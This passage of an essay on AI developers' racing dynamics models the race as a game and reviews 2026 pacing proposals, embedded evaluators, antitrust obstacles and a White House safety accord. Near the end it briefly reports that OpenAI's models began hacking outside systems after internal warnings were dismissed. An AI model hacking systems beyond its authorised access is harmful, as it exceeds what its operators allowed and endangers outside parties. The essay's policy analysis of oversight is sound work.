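(1 − *p*) × 1 − *p* × 9 = 1 − 10*p*

This is negative when *p* is above 10%, so a company that trusted its rival to pace would prefer to pace too. If a catastrophe is 99 times as bad as winning is good, the threshold falls to 1%. If the rival is racing, the company does better by racing too, because the risk will be run either way and racing gives it a chance to win. The game is therefore a stag hunt for anyone who thinks the risk is above the threshold.

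On these numbers, the race would be a stag hunt for Amodei, who reportedly puts the risk at 10–25%, but a prisoner's dilemma for someone who puts it at 2%. If two people with these views run the two leading companies, the optimist will race whatever the other does, and the pessimist will expect this and race too. This fits Matthew Barnett's suggestion that companies race because they disagree about the danger. In this case, evidence about the risk would do more good than promises.

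A company may also weigh the risks differently from the people it endangers. Its shareholders can lose only what they invested, while a catastrophe could kill people who own no shares. Unless company leaders care about more than profit, the race can therefore be a prisoner's dilemma for the companies even when it is a stag hunt for humanity.

Anthropic's own strategy raises another doubt. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, criticised the company for commenting in the autumn that "you can't do safety from second place". A company that believed this would have a reason to overtake a rival that slowed down. Amodei conceded that Anthropic could have handled some of the things Calvin listed better, including this comment, but he stands by its strategy of staying at the frontier.

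### What theorists expected

Real developers can also choose how carefully to race. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled teams that differ in skill and decide how much safety to give up for speed. In the model, the team with the best combination of skill and speed builds AI first, and a disaster is more likely the fewer precautions that team has taken.

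The result depends partly on a number called enmity, which runs from 0, where a team is as happy with a rival's safe victory as with its own, to 1, where it dislikes a rival's victory as much as a disaster. When two teams know each other's skill, the leader can take precautions equal to its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If it took more, the other team would gain by cutting corners to overtake it.

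Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.3, on a scale where a lead of 1 would let it take every precaution and still keep up with a rival that takes none. With an enmity of 1, the leader takes 30% of the possible precautions, and the risk of disaster is 70%. With an enmity of 0.5, it takes 60%, and the risk falls to 40%. People who think a Chinese victory would be a catastrophe have an enmity close to 1, so in this model their fear makes the race more dangerous.

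Having more teams in the race can also raise the risk. So can knowing how close the race is, because teams with that information may take fewer precautions. It may therefore help developers to know that their rivals are willing to slow down, but it may harm everyone if developers also learn exactly how far ahead or behind they are.

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield identified five things that make cooperation more likely. One is trust. The other four correspond to the payoffs in the table: a larger gain when all companies cooperate, a smaller loss for a company that cooperates alone, a smaller gain from taking advantage of a cooperative rival, and a larger loss when nobody cooperates.

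If a company would lose less by pacing alone, it can need much less confidence that its rival will pace too. In the stag hunt, raising the payoff for pacing alone from 0 to 1 would lower the confidence needed from 67% to 50%. Developers could get a similar effect by starting with small slowdowns, since a developer would lose little from these if the others didn't follow.

### Two letters from employees

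In February 2026 the Pentagon wanted permission to use AI models for mass surveillance inside the United States and for killing people without human oversight. Anthropic refused. Employees of Google and OpenAI responded with an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", asking their own leaders to "put aside their differences and stand together" in refusing too, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*.

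Google and OpenAI employees who signed an open letter accused the government of playing on each company's fear that its rival would yield. "That strategy only works if none of us know where the others stand," they wrote, as quoted in TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. Nearly a thousand people signed, so the letter gave employees of both companies good evidence of where their counterparts stood.

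It did not unite their employers. OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon, and Fortune (2026) reported in March that Amodei had called OpenAI's approach "safety theater" and Altman's public statements "straight up lies". The employees who signed did not decide which contracts their companies accepted. The companies may also have been in a prisoner's dilemma, since a developer can take a rival's business by accepting a contract the rival has refused, and knowing where the rival stands does not remove that temptation.

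On 4 June Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a way to coordinate a worldwide pause, according to Axios. It was worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI, which then does the same even faster. Anthropic also disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80% of its code.

The employees' statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) appeared on 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. Its signatories asked the US government to back "an international effort" to create the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier" of AI research done by AI systems. A day after the launch, the statement had 1,224 signatories, according to Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

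Support varied by company. In an early count that Mowshowitz reproduces, the signatories made up 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. The staff totals came from LinkedIn, so the percentages are approximate. Many people at Meta also signed, but Mowshowitz noticed that Elon Musk's AI company was missing. Senior people, who have more say in what their companies do, were much more likely to sign than the average employee.

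Both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement, and Altman said OpenAI helped shape its language. Their support makes the statement weaker evidence of an employee revolt, but stronger evidence that two leading companies were willing to discuss a slowdown.

Signing did not require anyone to slow down. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, had talked to many of the signatories and said they wanted the option of slowing down later, with a third party's support, but did not want a pause (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

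Nate Soares complained that the statement understated the danger. He wrote that the authorities would immediately close a bridge if engineers disagreed as much about whether it would collapse. Mowshowitz agreed with much of this but thought that stronger wording would have attracted fewer signatures. In the game, a mild statement can show more companies that their rivals are worried, but a developer that underestimates the danger may need a blunter warning before it prefers pacing to winning.

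John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI and now chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". He also wanted developers to start designing those mechanisms before the government got involved. But it would be more useful to establish common knowledge that each company would join a slowdown. An executive at OpenAI could read all 1,224 names and still not know whether Google would slow down if OpenAI did.

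### Amodei's three steps

On 12 September Amodei proposed a plan with three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives embedded evaluators ongoing, employee-like access to its work.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to how fast AI can progress without checks.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as both sides can verify them.

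Amodei committed Anthropic to the first step whatever its rivals did. The second step requires the other companies' cooperation and government help, because competition law may forbid some agreements between rivals. He did not think the steps had to happen strictly in order.

For the third step, he described several possible agreements. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that he thought a ban on obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, was the most feasible. A shared system for testing models before release would be harder, and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement harder still. He compared the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side with a deterrent. If countries can slow down while keeping most of their advantage, each risks less by cooperating.

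Berkowitz (2026) describes in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* how three rival leaders answered on the same day. Within about an hour, Musk, who had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, wrote that "Dario is right". Altman then agreed that "we need to pace the frontier". In the evening Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, called the direction correct but said "the details need working through".

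Altman went further than Musk and Hassabis, who endorsed the plan in those posts without committing their companies to any part of it. Altman called embedded evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would have them too and did not need to wait for a law or an exemption from competition rules before working on safety. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg opposed a coordinated slowdown, according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026).

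David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down before any law required it. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know that the proposal was "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to get rules that suited them. But a company that expects its rivals to race has reason to refuse even if it sincerely wants a joint slowdown. A fairer test is whether it would promise to slow down if the others did.

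### How embedded evaluators could check a promise

Rivals can't easily tell whether a company is keeping a promise to slow down. They can see when it releases a model, but not when it trains one or how much it uses its models to speed up its own research. Amodei therefore considers embedded evaluators the key to verifying any commitment on pacing. These evaluators would have offices, access badges and company laptops. They would check that the company follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and help judge whether its training methods produce aligned models.

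Checking matters because it limits how long a company can cheat unnoticed. Suppose the companies play the prisoner's dilemma every month and have agreed to pace. A company that secretly races gets 5 a month instead of 4. When its rival finds out and starts racing too, both get 2. Compared with keeping the agreement, the cheating company gains 1 for every month it goes unnoticed and loses 2 for every month afterwards.

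If the rival finds out after one month, one month of retaliation is enough to leave the cheater worse off. If detection takes a year, the cheater still benefits unless retaliation lasts more than six months. A company that gained a decisive lead during that year might never face retaliation. Quick detection could therefore make an agreement stable even without fines, as long as no company can win the race before it is caught.

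Anthropic and OpenAI have now both given access to outside evaluators. In *An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic announced in October that six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had employee-like access. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can insist on narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI described its agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

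OpenAI has more organisations evaluating it, but their number is a poor guide to how much they can see. An evaluator with a narrow scope could do excellent work on one model and miss a training run elsewhere in the company. A delay in publication could also matter a great deal for pacing, because the rival would keep its side of the agreement in the meantime.

METR works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it could in principle tell each company that the other was keeping a promise without revealing how good either company's unreleased models were. That would give each a reason to trust the other while avoiding the danger that Armstrong and his colleagues found when competitors know how close a race is.

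However, evaluators can't verify a slowdown that a company never promised. They also have no power to stop a company from racing, as Amodei describes their role. They can report what they find, and rivals, customers, employees or governments then have to respond.

Four other companies have endorsed outside evaluation in weaker terms. On 29 September Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia joined OpenAI and Anthropic in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that the one-page document calls for outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Kanchwala (2026), in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*, points out that the accord is voluntary and creates no legally binding rules. Trump called it "morally binding", while Amodei called it only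 "a start".

### How much has anyone promised to slow down?

Anthropic has taken two unilateral measures to slow down. At the end of November, it promised that for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable, which evaluators could check. It also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (Parekh, 2026).

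Amodei wants the law to require a much longer wait, of 60 to 90 days. The difference makes sense if Anthropic is afraid of falling behind its rivals, since a law would delay them too. The difference also gives a rough idea of how much Anthropic is willing to slow down alone.

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, thinks the voluntary wait is hopelessly short. He had earlier compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and accused Amodei of proposing to slow to about 50 km/h when he needed to stop. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he changed the 50 to 85.

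Häggström assumes, for the sake of argument, that AI would go through six more generations after it began improving itself rapidly. Even if each wait delayed the next model by the full length of the wait, six waits of 14 days would gain only 84 days. Six waits of 60 to 90 days would gain about 12 to 18 months, roughly the lower end of the extra year or two that Amodei hopes to spend on alignment. The real delay would probably be shorter, because Anthropic could continue its research with older models while it waited.

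A short wait could still be a worthwhile first step, and it would let METR show that outsiders can verify such a limit. If OpenAI and Google copied it, the three companies could lengthen the wait together. If they didn't, Anthropic would have lost only two weeks on each model and learned that its example was not enough.

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, doubts that American developers could gain enough time alone. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to convince China that the United States was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China were determined to race anyway, he would resume research as slowly as possible without losing the race.

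Under his plan, the United States would risk pausing alone for a while to build trust. This makes sense if the race between the two countries is a stag hunt, because a risky pause would give China better evidence of American intentions than a speech would. If the race is a prisoner's dilemma, China would use the pause to catch up. The United States could limit China's gain by starting again, but it would have to notice in time that China was still racing.

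### Promises that depend on what others do

A company that is afraid to slow down alone can commit to slowing down if the others do too. It loses nothing if they refuse, so it can't reject such a commitment on the grounds that someone else would keep going.

In September 2025 the protester Michaël Trazzi went on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London office. He wanted its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, to say publicly that DeepMind would stop developing frontier models if the other major companies did too. Hassabis has since said he would support a pause under certain conditions, but that general support leaves him free to decide later whether the other companies have done enough.

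OpenAI made an early conditional commitment in its 2018 charter. It promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" another project if that project was careful, shared OpenAI's values and came close to building human-level AI first. The charter's example of a typical trigger was a better-than-even chance of success within two years. But OpenAI would have to judge the rival's values and chances itself, so it could always decide that the conditions had not been met.

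Conditions can also weaken a promise. Some developers' safety policies let them relax a safeguard if a competitor goes ahead without one. This protects a company from having to slow down alone, but it gives rivals no reason to slow down, and one reckless developer could lead the others to relax their safeguards one after another. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei defended Anthropic's retreat from unilateral commitments as necessary for flexibility. Replacing them with a commitment to stop whenever its main rivals did would have kept some of that flexibility and given those rivals an offer to respond to.

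| Commitment | Who has made it by December 2026 | What holds them to it |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing that AI may need pacing | Amodei, Altman, Musk and Hassabis | Nothing, since it requires no action |
| Admitting embedded evaluators | Anthropic and OpenAI | Their reputations |
| Waiting 14 days before using a new model to improve later ones | Anthropic | Its reputation, and evaluators who could report a breach |
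| Outside evaluation under the White House accord | Six companies | Their reputations |
| Slowing down by a stated amount if named rivals do | Apparently nobody | – |
| A legally binding joint slowdown | Nobody | – |

The empty rows matter most for a joint slowdown. Developers have moved a long way since February, when employees of two companies could only tell their leaders where they stood. But they have mostly moved towards agreeing about the problem and letting outsiders monitor them, and neither requires Google to slow down when OpenAI does.

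*Coordinated Pausing*, a paper from GovAI, describes how developers could fill the gap. They would test their models for dangerous capabilities. If one model failed, its developer would pause certain work and the others would pause related work, until they had adequate safeguards. The paper sets out four versions:

- Each developer decides voluntarily whether to pause, under pressure from the public.
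- The developers agree in advance to pause under certain conditions.
- One auditor tests all the developers' models, and they agree to pause if any model fails.
- The law requires developers to run the tests and to pause if they find dangerous capabilities.

OpenAI's pauses this year resembled a voluntary shared slowdown, except that its rivals did not pause too. METR has worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic and could become a shared auditor, but neither company has agreed to pause when the other's model fails a test.

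A conditional commitment also needs a way to start. If Anthropic will slow down only after OpenAI has, and OpenAI only after Anthropic has, both can keep racing without breaking their word. They could agree on a start date, or agree that the promise takes effect once enough companies have signed. Anthropic could, for example, offer to lengthen its wait from 14 days to 60 on the day OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI signed the same promise, for as long as evaluators confirmed that all five were keeping it.

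Such a promise would be specific enough that critics could ask each company by name whether it had signed. A refusal would be much harder to explain than a decision not to slow down alone. Criticism would then hurt companies that refused more than those that signed, and that kind of penalty can change a prisoner's dilemma.

Requiring every company to sign would give Zuckerberg a veto. If three signatures were enough, the others could go ahead without Meta, but they would risk Meta gaining on them. They would also need to know that the agreement was legal. *Coordinated Pausing* lists competition law among the main obstacles, because rivals who agree to hold back their products can look like a cartel.

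## What do competition law and governments allow?

A frontier developer in the United States can slow down on its own without breaking competition law, but it may break the law if it agrees with its rivals to slow down. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American statute against cartels, prohibits "every contract, combination ..., or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". So even if every AI company accepts that the whole industry is moving too fast, they could face legal action for agreeing to slow down together.

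Judges assess most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits for competition against the harm. But they condemn a few kinds automatically, or "per se", without considering the companies' reasons. Agreements to limit output are a standard example, because rivals who all produce less can charge more. Felstead (2026) points out in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a coordinated pause looks much like such an agreement, because rivals would promise one another not to build or launch new models for a while. If a court treated the pause as a limit on output, the companies would lose, however dangerous their technology was.

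### Four kinds of pause

Felstead, a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, applies this to *Coordinated Pausing*, in which Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett propose that developers pause when one of their models proves dangerous in tests. The legal risk depends on how firmly the companies bind themselves to pause.

If each developer decides for itself to pause under public pressure, the legal risk is low because the companies haven't agreed to anything. But public pressure alone has a poor record of getting all developers to pause at once. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all developers to pause large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no developer paused. Felstead thinks this was because none of them could be confident the others would follow.

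If the developers sign an agreement, each company promises its competitors that it will supply less, which a court might automatically find illegal. Five developers would run this risk if they promised to lengthen a waiting period on the day they all signed. Even a looser exchange of promises could create legal risk. In June Anthropic wrote that "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" if other leading developers verifiably did the same. That is only an expectation, but if OpenAI and Google had replied that they would too, a lawyer could have argued that the three had a deal.

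**Each developer signs a separate contract with a shared auditor.** The auditor tests the models and decides when to trigger a pause, so the companies make no promises directly to one another. Felstead considers this easier to defend. But if OpenAI's model failed a test, Anthropic might have to stop work on a similar model, so a judge could still conclude that the rivals were restraining each other through the auditor.

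If the law requires AI companies to pause development, most of the antitrust problem disappears, because a company that obeys a legal requirement is not conspiring with its competitors.

| Who decides on the pause | Antitrust risk | Must a reckless American rival pause? |
|---|---|---|
| Each developer | Low | No |
| The developers, by agreement | High | Only if it has signed |
| A shared auditor | In between | Only if it has signed |
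| The law | Very low | Yes |

Rivals need firm commitments, verification and penalties before they can trust each other to slow down, but Felstead notes that the same features would help a plaintiff prove an illegal agreement. A vague promise is safer in court, but competitors have less reason to believe it.

### Would safety be a good defence?

If a court applied the rule of reason to a pause, the companies could at least explain why they had agreed to it, but the precedents aren't encouraging. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to worse engineering and endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had decided that competition produces better results, and the engineers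 could not ask judges to decide otherwise for their profession.

Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient toward AI companies that agree to a monitored pause beginning only when a model fails a test. His reason is that an AI catastrophe would mostly harm people who had no part in any sale, whereas people who hire an engineer can compare quality as well as price. The Supreme Court has also made exceptions. *NCAA v. Board of Regents*, which he quotes for the rule against output limits, concerned restrictions on televised college football. The Court considered the reasons for the restrictions because a sports league can't exist unless its teams agree on some things, but it still ruled against the league.

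Companies also have to consider the cost of being sued, even if they expect to win. A successful plaintiff can recover three times the damage. Suppose that 10 million people each pay $240 a year for a chatbot, and a court finds that a slowdown made their subscriptions worth 5% less for one year:

3 × 10 million × $240 × 0.05 = $360 million

OpenAI was reportedly seeking new funding in September at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, so it could afford this. A developer whose leaders put the risk of catastrophe at 10% would struggle to argue that a cost of this size outweighed the danger. But the case could last for years, other customers and state governments could bring their own cases, and a court could order the companies to end the pause.

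Legal costs can also prevent a joint slowdown even when two AI companies trust each other. In the stag hunt between them, each gets 4 if both pace, and 3 if it races while the other paces. If an agreement has an expected legal cost of 1.5, the payoff from pacing together falls to 2.5, and each company would do better by racing even if it were certain that its rival would pace. Any expected legal cost above 1 would turn the stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma in this way.

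### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September, six days after Amodei published his plan for pacing, four paying subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's AI company, also known as xAI) in a federal court in northern California. They want to represent everyone in the country who pays for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). They argue that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, and that customers will get less for their money as a result.

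The alleged agreement consists largely of public statements. The plaintiffs say it began with the employees' statement in July, and that most of the coordination happened on 12 September, when Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis endorsed Amodei's essay within hours.

To win, the plaintiffs will have to show that these statements amounted to an agreement. Praising an essay doesn't commit a company to doing what it recommends, and rivals can act alike without having agreed to. Altman did say that OpenAI would admit embedded evaluators, but an evaluator doesn't slow a company down. The July statement is weaker evidence still, because its signatories asked the government to act. The plaintiffs say they don't object to AI companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, or even for an antitrust exemption.

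They don't object to caution either. They say any of the companies may slow down on its own, but the companies may not take the "shortcut" of agreeing to "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability". Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, warned that AI "could kill us all" if the companies control its safety through private, self-serving agreements. He shares the fear behind much of the criticism of the industry but doesn't trust the industry to act on it.

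The point about accountability has some merit. Companies that negotiate a common standard may settle on one that the least careful of them can easily meet, and the others could then use it as an excuse to do no more. But the plaintiffs' alternative is for each developer to slow down alone, which developers say they can't do while less careful rivals carry on. Unless the government steps in, a victory for the subscribers would not weaken the "someone else" argument.

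None of the companies had commented when Huamani reported on the case the next day, and no ruling seems to have been reported by early December. Even so, the case gives executives a reason to say less. A developer can reassure its rivals by announcing that it would join a slowdown, but someone may quote the announcement in court.

### Should the companies get an exemption?

Amodei had anticipated the legal problem in his September essay, where he asked the US government to mediate discussions between developers "or at least enable" them. He wrote that officials would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" but would not need to take part.

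A waiver of this kind might protect less than it seems to, because permission to talk about safety doesn't cover an agreement to pause. Felstead also notes that state attorneys general don't have to follow federal decisions about which cases to pursue, and private customers can sue as well. Even if the Justice Department promised not to pursue Anthropic, the company could still face a case like the subscribers' one, so full protection would have to come from Congress.

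Federal agencies can still reduce the uncertainty. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission have opened a joint inquiry into how competitors may work together, and several submissions asked the agencies to protect cooperation on AI safety. Felstead would like new guidelines to explain when a pause should be judged under the rule of reason.

Others don't want the companies to have any exemption. Senator Josh Hawley said "there is no world" in which he would grant one to "the most powerful companies in the history of the world", because they could use it to collude and stifle competition. He doesn't defend the industry's safety record, and had opened an investigation into the Hugging Face break-in the same month. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026), published in the *Washington Monthly*, calls the request for an exemption "a ruse" and proposes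 a structure for safety talks until "real leadership arrives in Washington".

An exemption could harm competition. If OpenAI and Google discuss when it would be safe to release a model, they are also discussing when each will launch a product. Each could then delay an expensive improvement without worrying that the other would make it first. They could also agree on safety requirements that a smaller competitor couldn't afford.

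Altman gave the sceptics some support when he said that OpenAI didn't need an exemption to get started. Companies don't need one for anything they can do alone, such as admitting evaluators, but they do need one for a shared speed limit, which is the part of Amodei's plan that creates the legal risk. So the charge of a ruse is more convincing against a broad exemption than a narrow one. Felstead also opposes a general exemption, and wants conditions that would stop companies from using safety as cover for ordinary collusion. Congress could, for example, require a government official to attend every meeting and forbid any discussion of prices.

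### The White House Accord

President Trump at first rejected the calls for regulation. He called efforts to limit AI part of a "conspiracy" and asked why the industry's leaders would want rules that could "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". On 19 September he said he would form an AI task force and appoint an "AI czar", but gave few details.

Ten days later he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. As Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, explain, the document is about AI in general, because "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for the technology. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control that it asks of companies that train and deploy frontier models:

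1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how well aligned they are, during training and after release. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and should ensure that models don't hack other systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
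4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to establish safety standards and best practices. According to the text, it may eventually make sense to turn these measures into law, but the companies committed to them regardless.

The Accord applies one standard to six rivals, including Meta, whose chief executive opposes a coordinated slowdown. A critic can now ask each company who its outside auditor is. But a company could satisfy all four layers and still train models as fast as its computers allowed. A company that ignored them would face no legal penalty, whereas a nuclear regulator can close an operator's plant. Trump told reporters that AI companies should police themselves.

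On the day of the signing, Basu reports, the *New York Times* published an investigation which found that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The case shows how self-policing can fail. Staff had noticed a problem, as the second layer of the Accord intends, but their leaders had not acted. A board committee might have overruled the executives, but only if the warnings reached it and its members were willing to delay the company's work.

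The Accord probably adds little to the companies' antitrust risk, because a promise to hire an auditor doesn't limit what anyone sells. But it is not a statute, so it doesn't protect them if they discuss slowing down at their regular meetings. Basu reports that White House adviser David Sacks presented the signing as a success in itself, with the companies "accepting responsibility" for safety.

### One law for every developer

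Amodei wanted to go further. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei offered what he called an early outline of possible legislation, with five principles:

1. **Risk assessment requirements.** Developers would have to assess the risks of the models they release commercially. Anthropic has long supported such requirements, and California's law SB 53 already contains some.
2. **Testing and auditing.** Developers could no longer choose whether to let outsiders check their work.
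3. **Embedded evaluators.** The law would require the employee-like access that Anthropic now gives voluntarily.
4. **Speed limits on self-improvement.** These would prevent full recursive self-improvement, for instance by making a developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to build better ones.
5. **Pacing the frontier.** The law would also cover the wider slowdown that Amodei called for in September.

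Risk assessments, audits and evaluators would show how carefully each company works, but would not stop any company from racing. Only the speed limits and the general pacing of frontier development directly address the fear that someone else will get ahead.

Within one country, a law could remove a company's fear that a reckless rival will overtake it. In the worked example, a joint slowdown cuts the total risk from 25.5% to 10.8%, but company A can't count on its rivals to join. If every developer is American and the law makes them all slow down, A loses its reason to hurry.

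A company doesn't have to trust its rivals to obey such a law as long as the penalties are high enough. In the prisoner's dilemma between two developers, a penalty above 2 makes pacing the better choice whatever the rival does. The penalty has to be larger if some violations go unnoticed. If inspectors catch half of them, the fine has to be above 4, because a fine of 4 averages only 2 per violation. If they catch nine in ten, about 2.3 is enough. Amodei's evaluators would therefore make his speed limits easier to enforce.

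A legal standard could still be too weak, arrive too late, or suit the company that proposed it. In June Felstead called legislation the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term. The midterm elections improved its chances, since Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January. Parekh describes the approach as "a federal floor, not a ceiling", which would leave states free to set stricter rules. But Trump could veto any bill, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, is a powerful opponent of Amodei. The two have disagreed all year about China and open-source AI, and Huang was due before a Senate committee on 3 December.

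Dave Karpf doesn't want Amodei to set the pace, but he agrees that the government should. He argues that nothing about AI's future is inevitable, because regulation can reward some uses of a technology and punish others. On this view, whether "someone else will build it" depends partly on what the law allows.

### Developers in other countries

An American law can't make a Chinese company slow down, so the "someone else" argument applies to countries as well as companies. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent used it when he rejected a pause in September because China would not join one. Axios quotes him as adding, "If they were to pull ahead of us on AI, then nothing else matters."

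How far a slowdown would set the United States back depends on its length. Felstead cites METR's finding that the length of software tasks AI can complete by itself doubles roughly every four months. If Chinese developers kept up that rate while American ones made no progress, the tasks Chinese models could complete would become about 8% longer in 14 days and about 67% longer in 90 days. These figures overstate the loss from Amodei's speed limit, because American researchers could continue working with their older models while they waited. But they would have to wait again after each new frontier model, so the losses could add up.

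Bessent's objection is also much weaker against Amodei's first three principles. Outside auditors and embedded evaluators might take up some of a developer's time, but they don't have to delay its research for months. The United States could require both even if it were certain that China would never slow down.

An agreement with China would get round the objection to speed limits, and the two governments have taken a small step towards cooperation. During a Chinese state visit in September, the White House announced a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed in a footnote to his November essay. If an AI agent broke into computers in the other country, a quick explanation over the hotline might persuade the victims that it was an accident and not an attack. But each side decides what to report, so neither can use the hotline to tell whether the other is racing. The Cold War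 offers an encouraging precedent, since Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963 and agreed their first limits on long-range nuclear missiles nine years later, but AI is moving too fast for a similar wait to be much comfort.

Some campaigners want an international agreement much sooner. Hiscott and Hendrycks report the launch of Team Human, a public movement demanding an agreement to slow AI down. Members of the public can ask for this without the legal risk AI companies face, because they aren't competitors agreeing to produce less.
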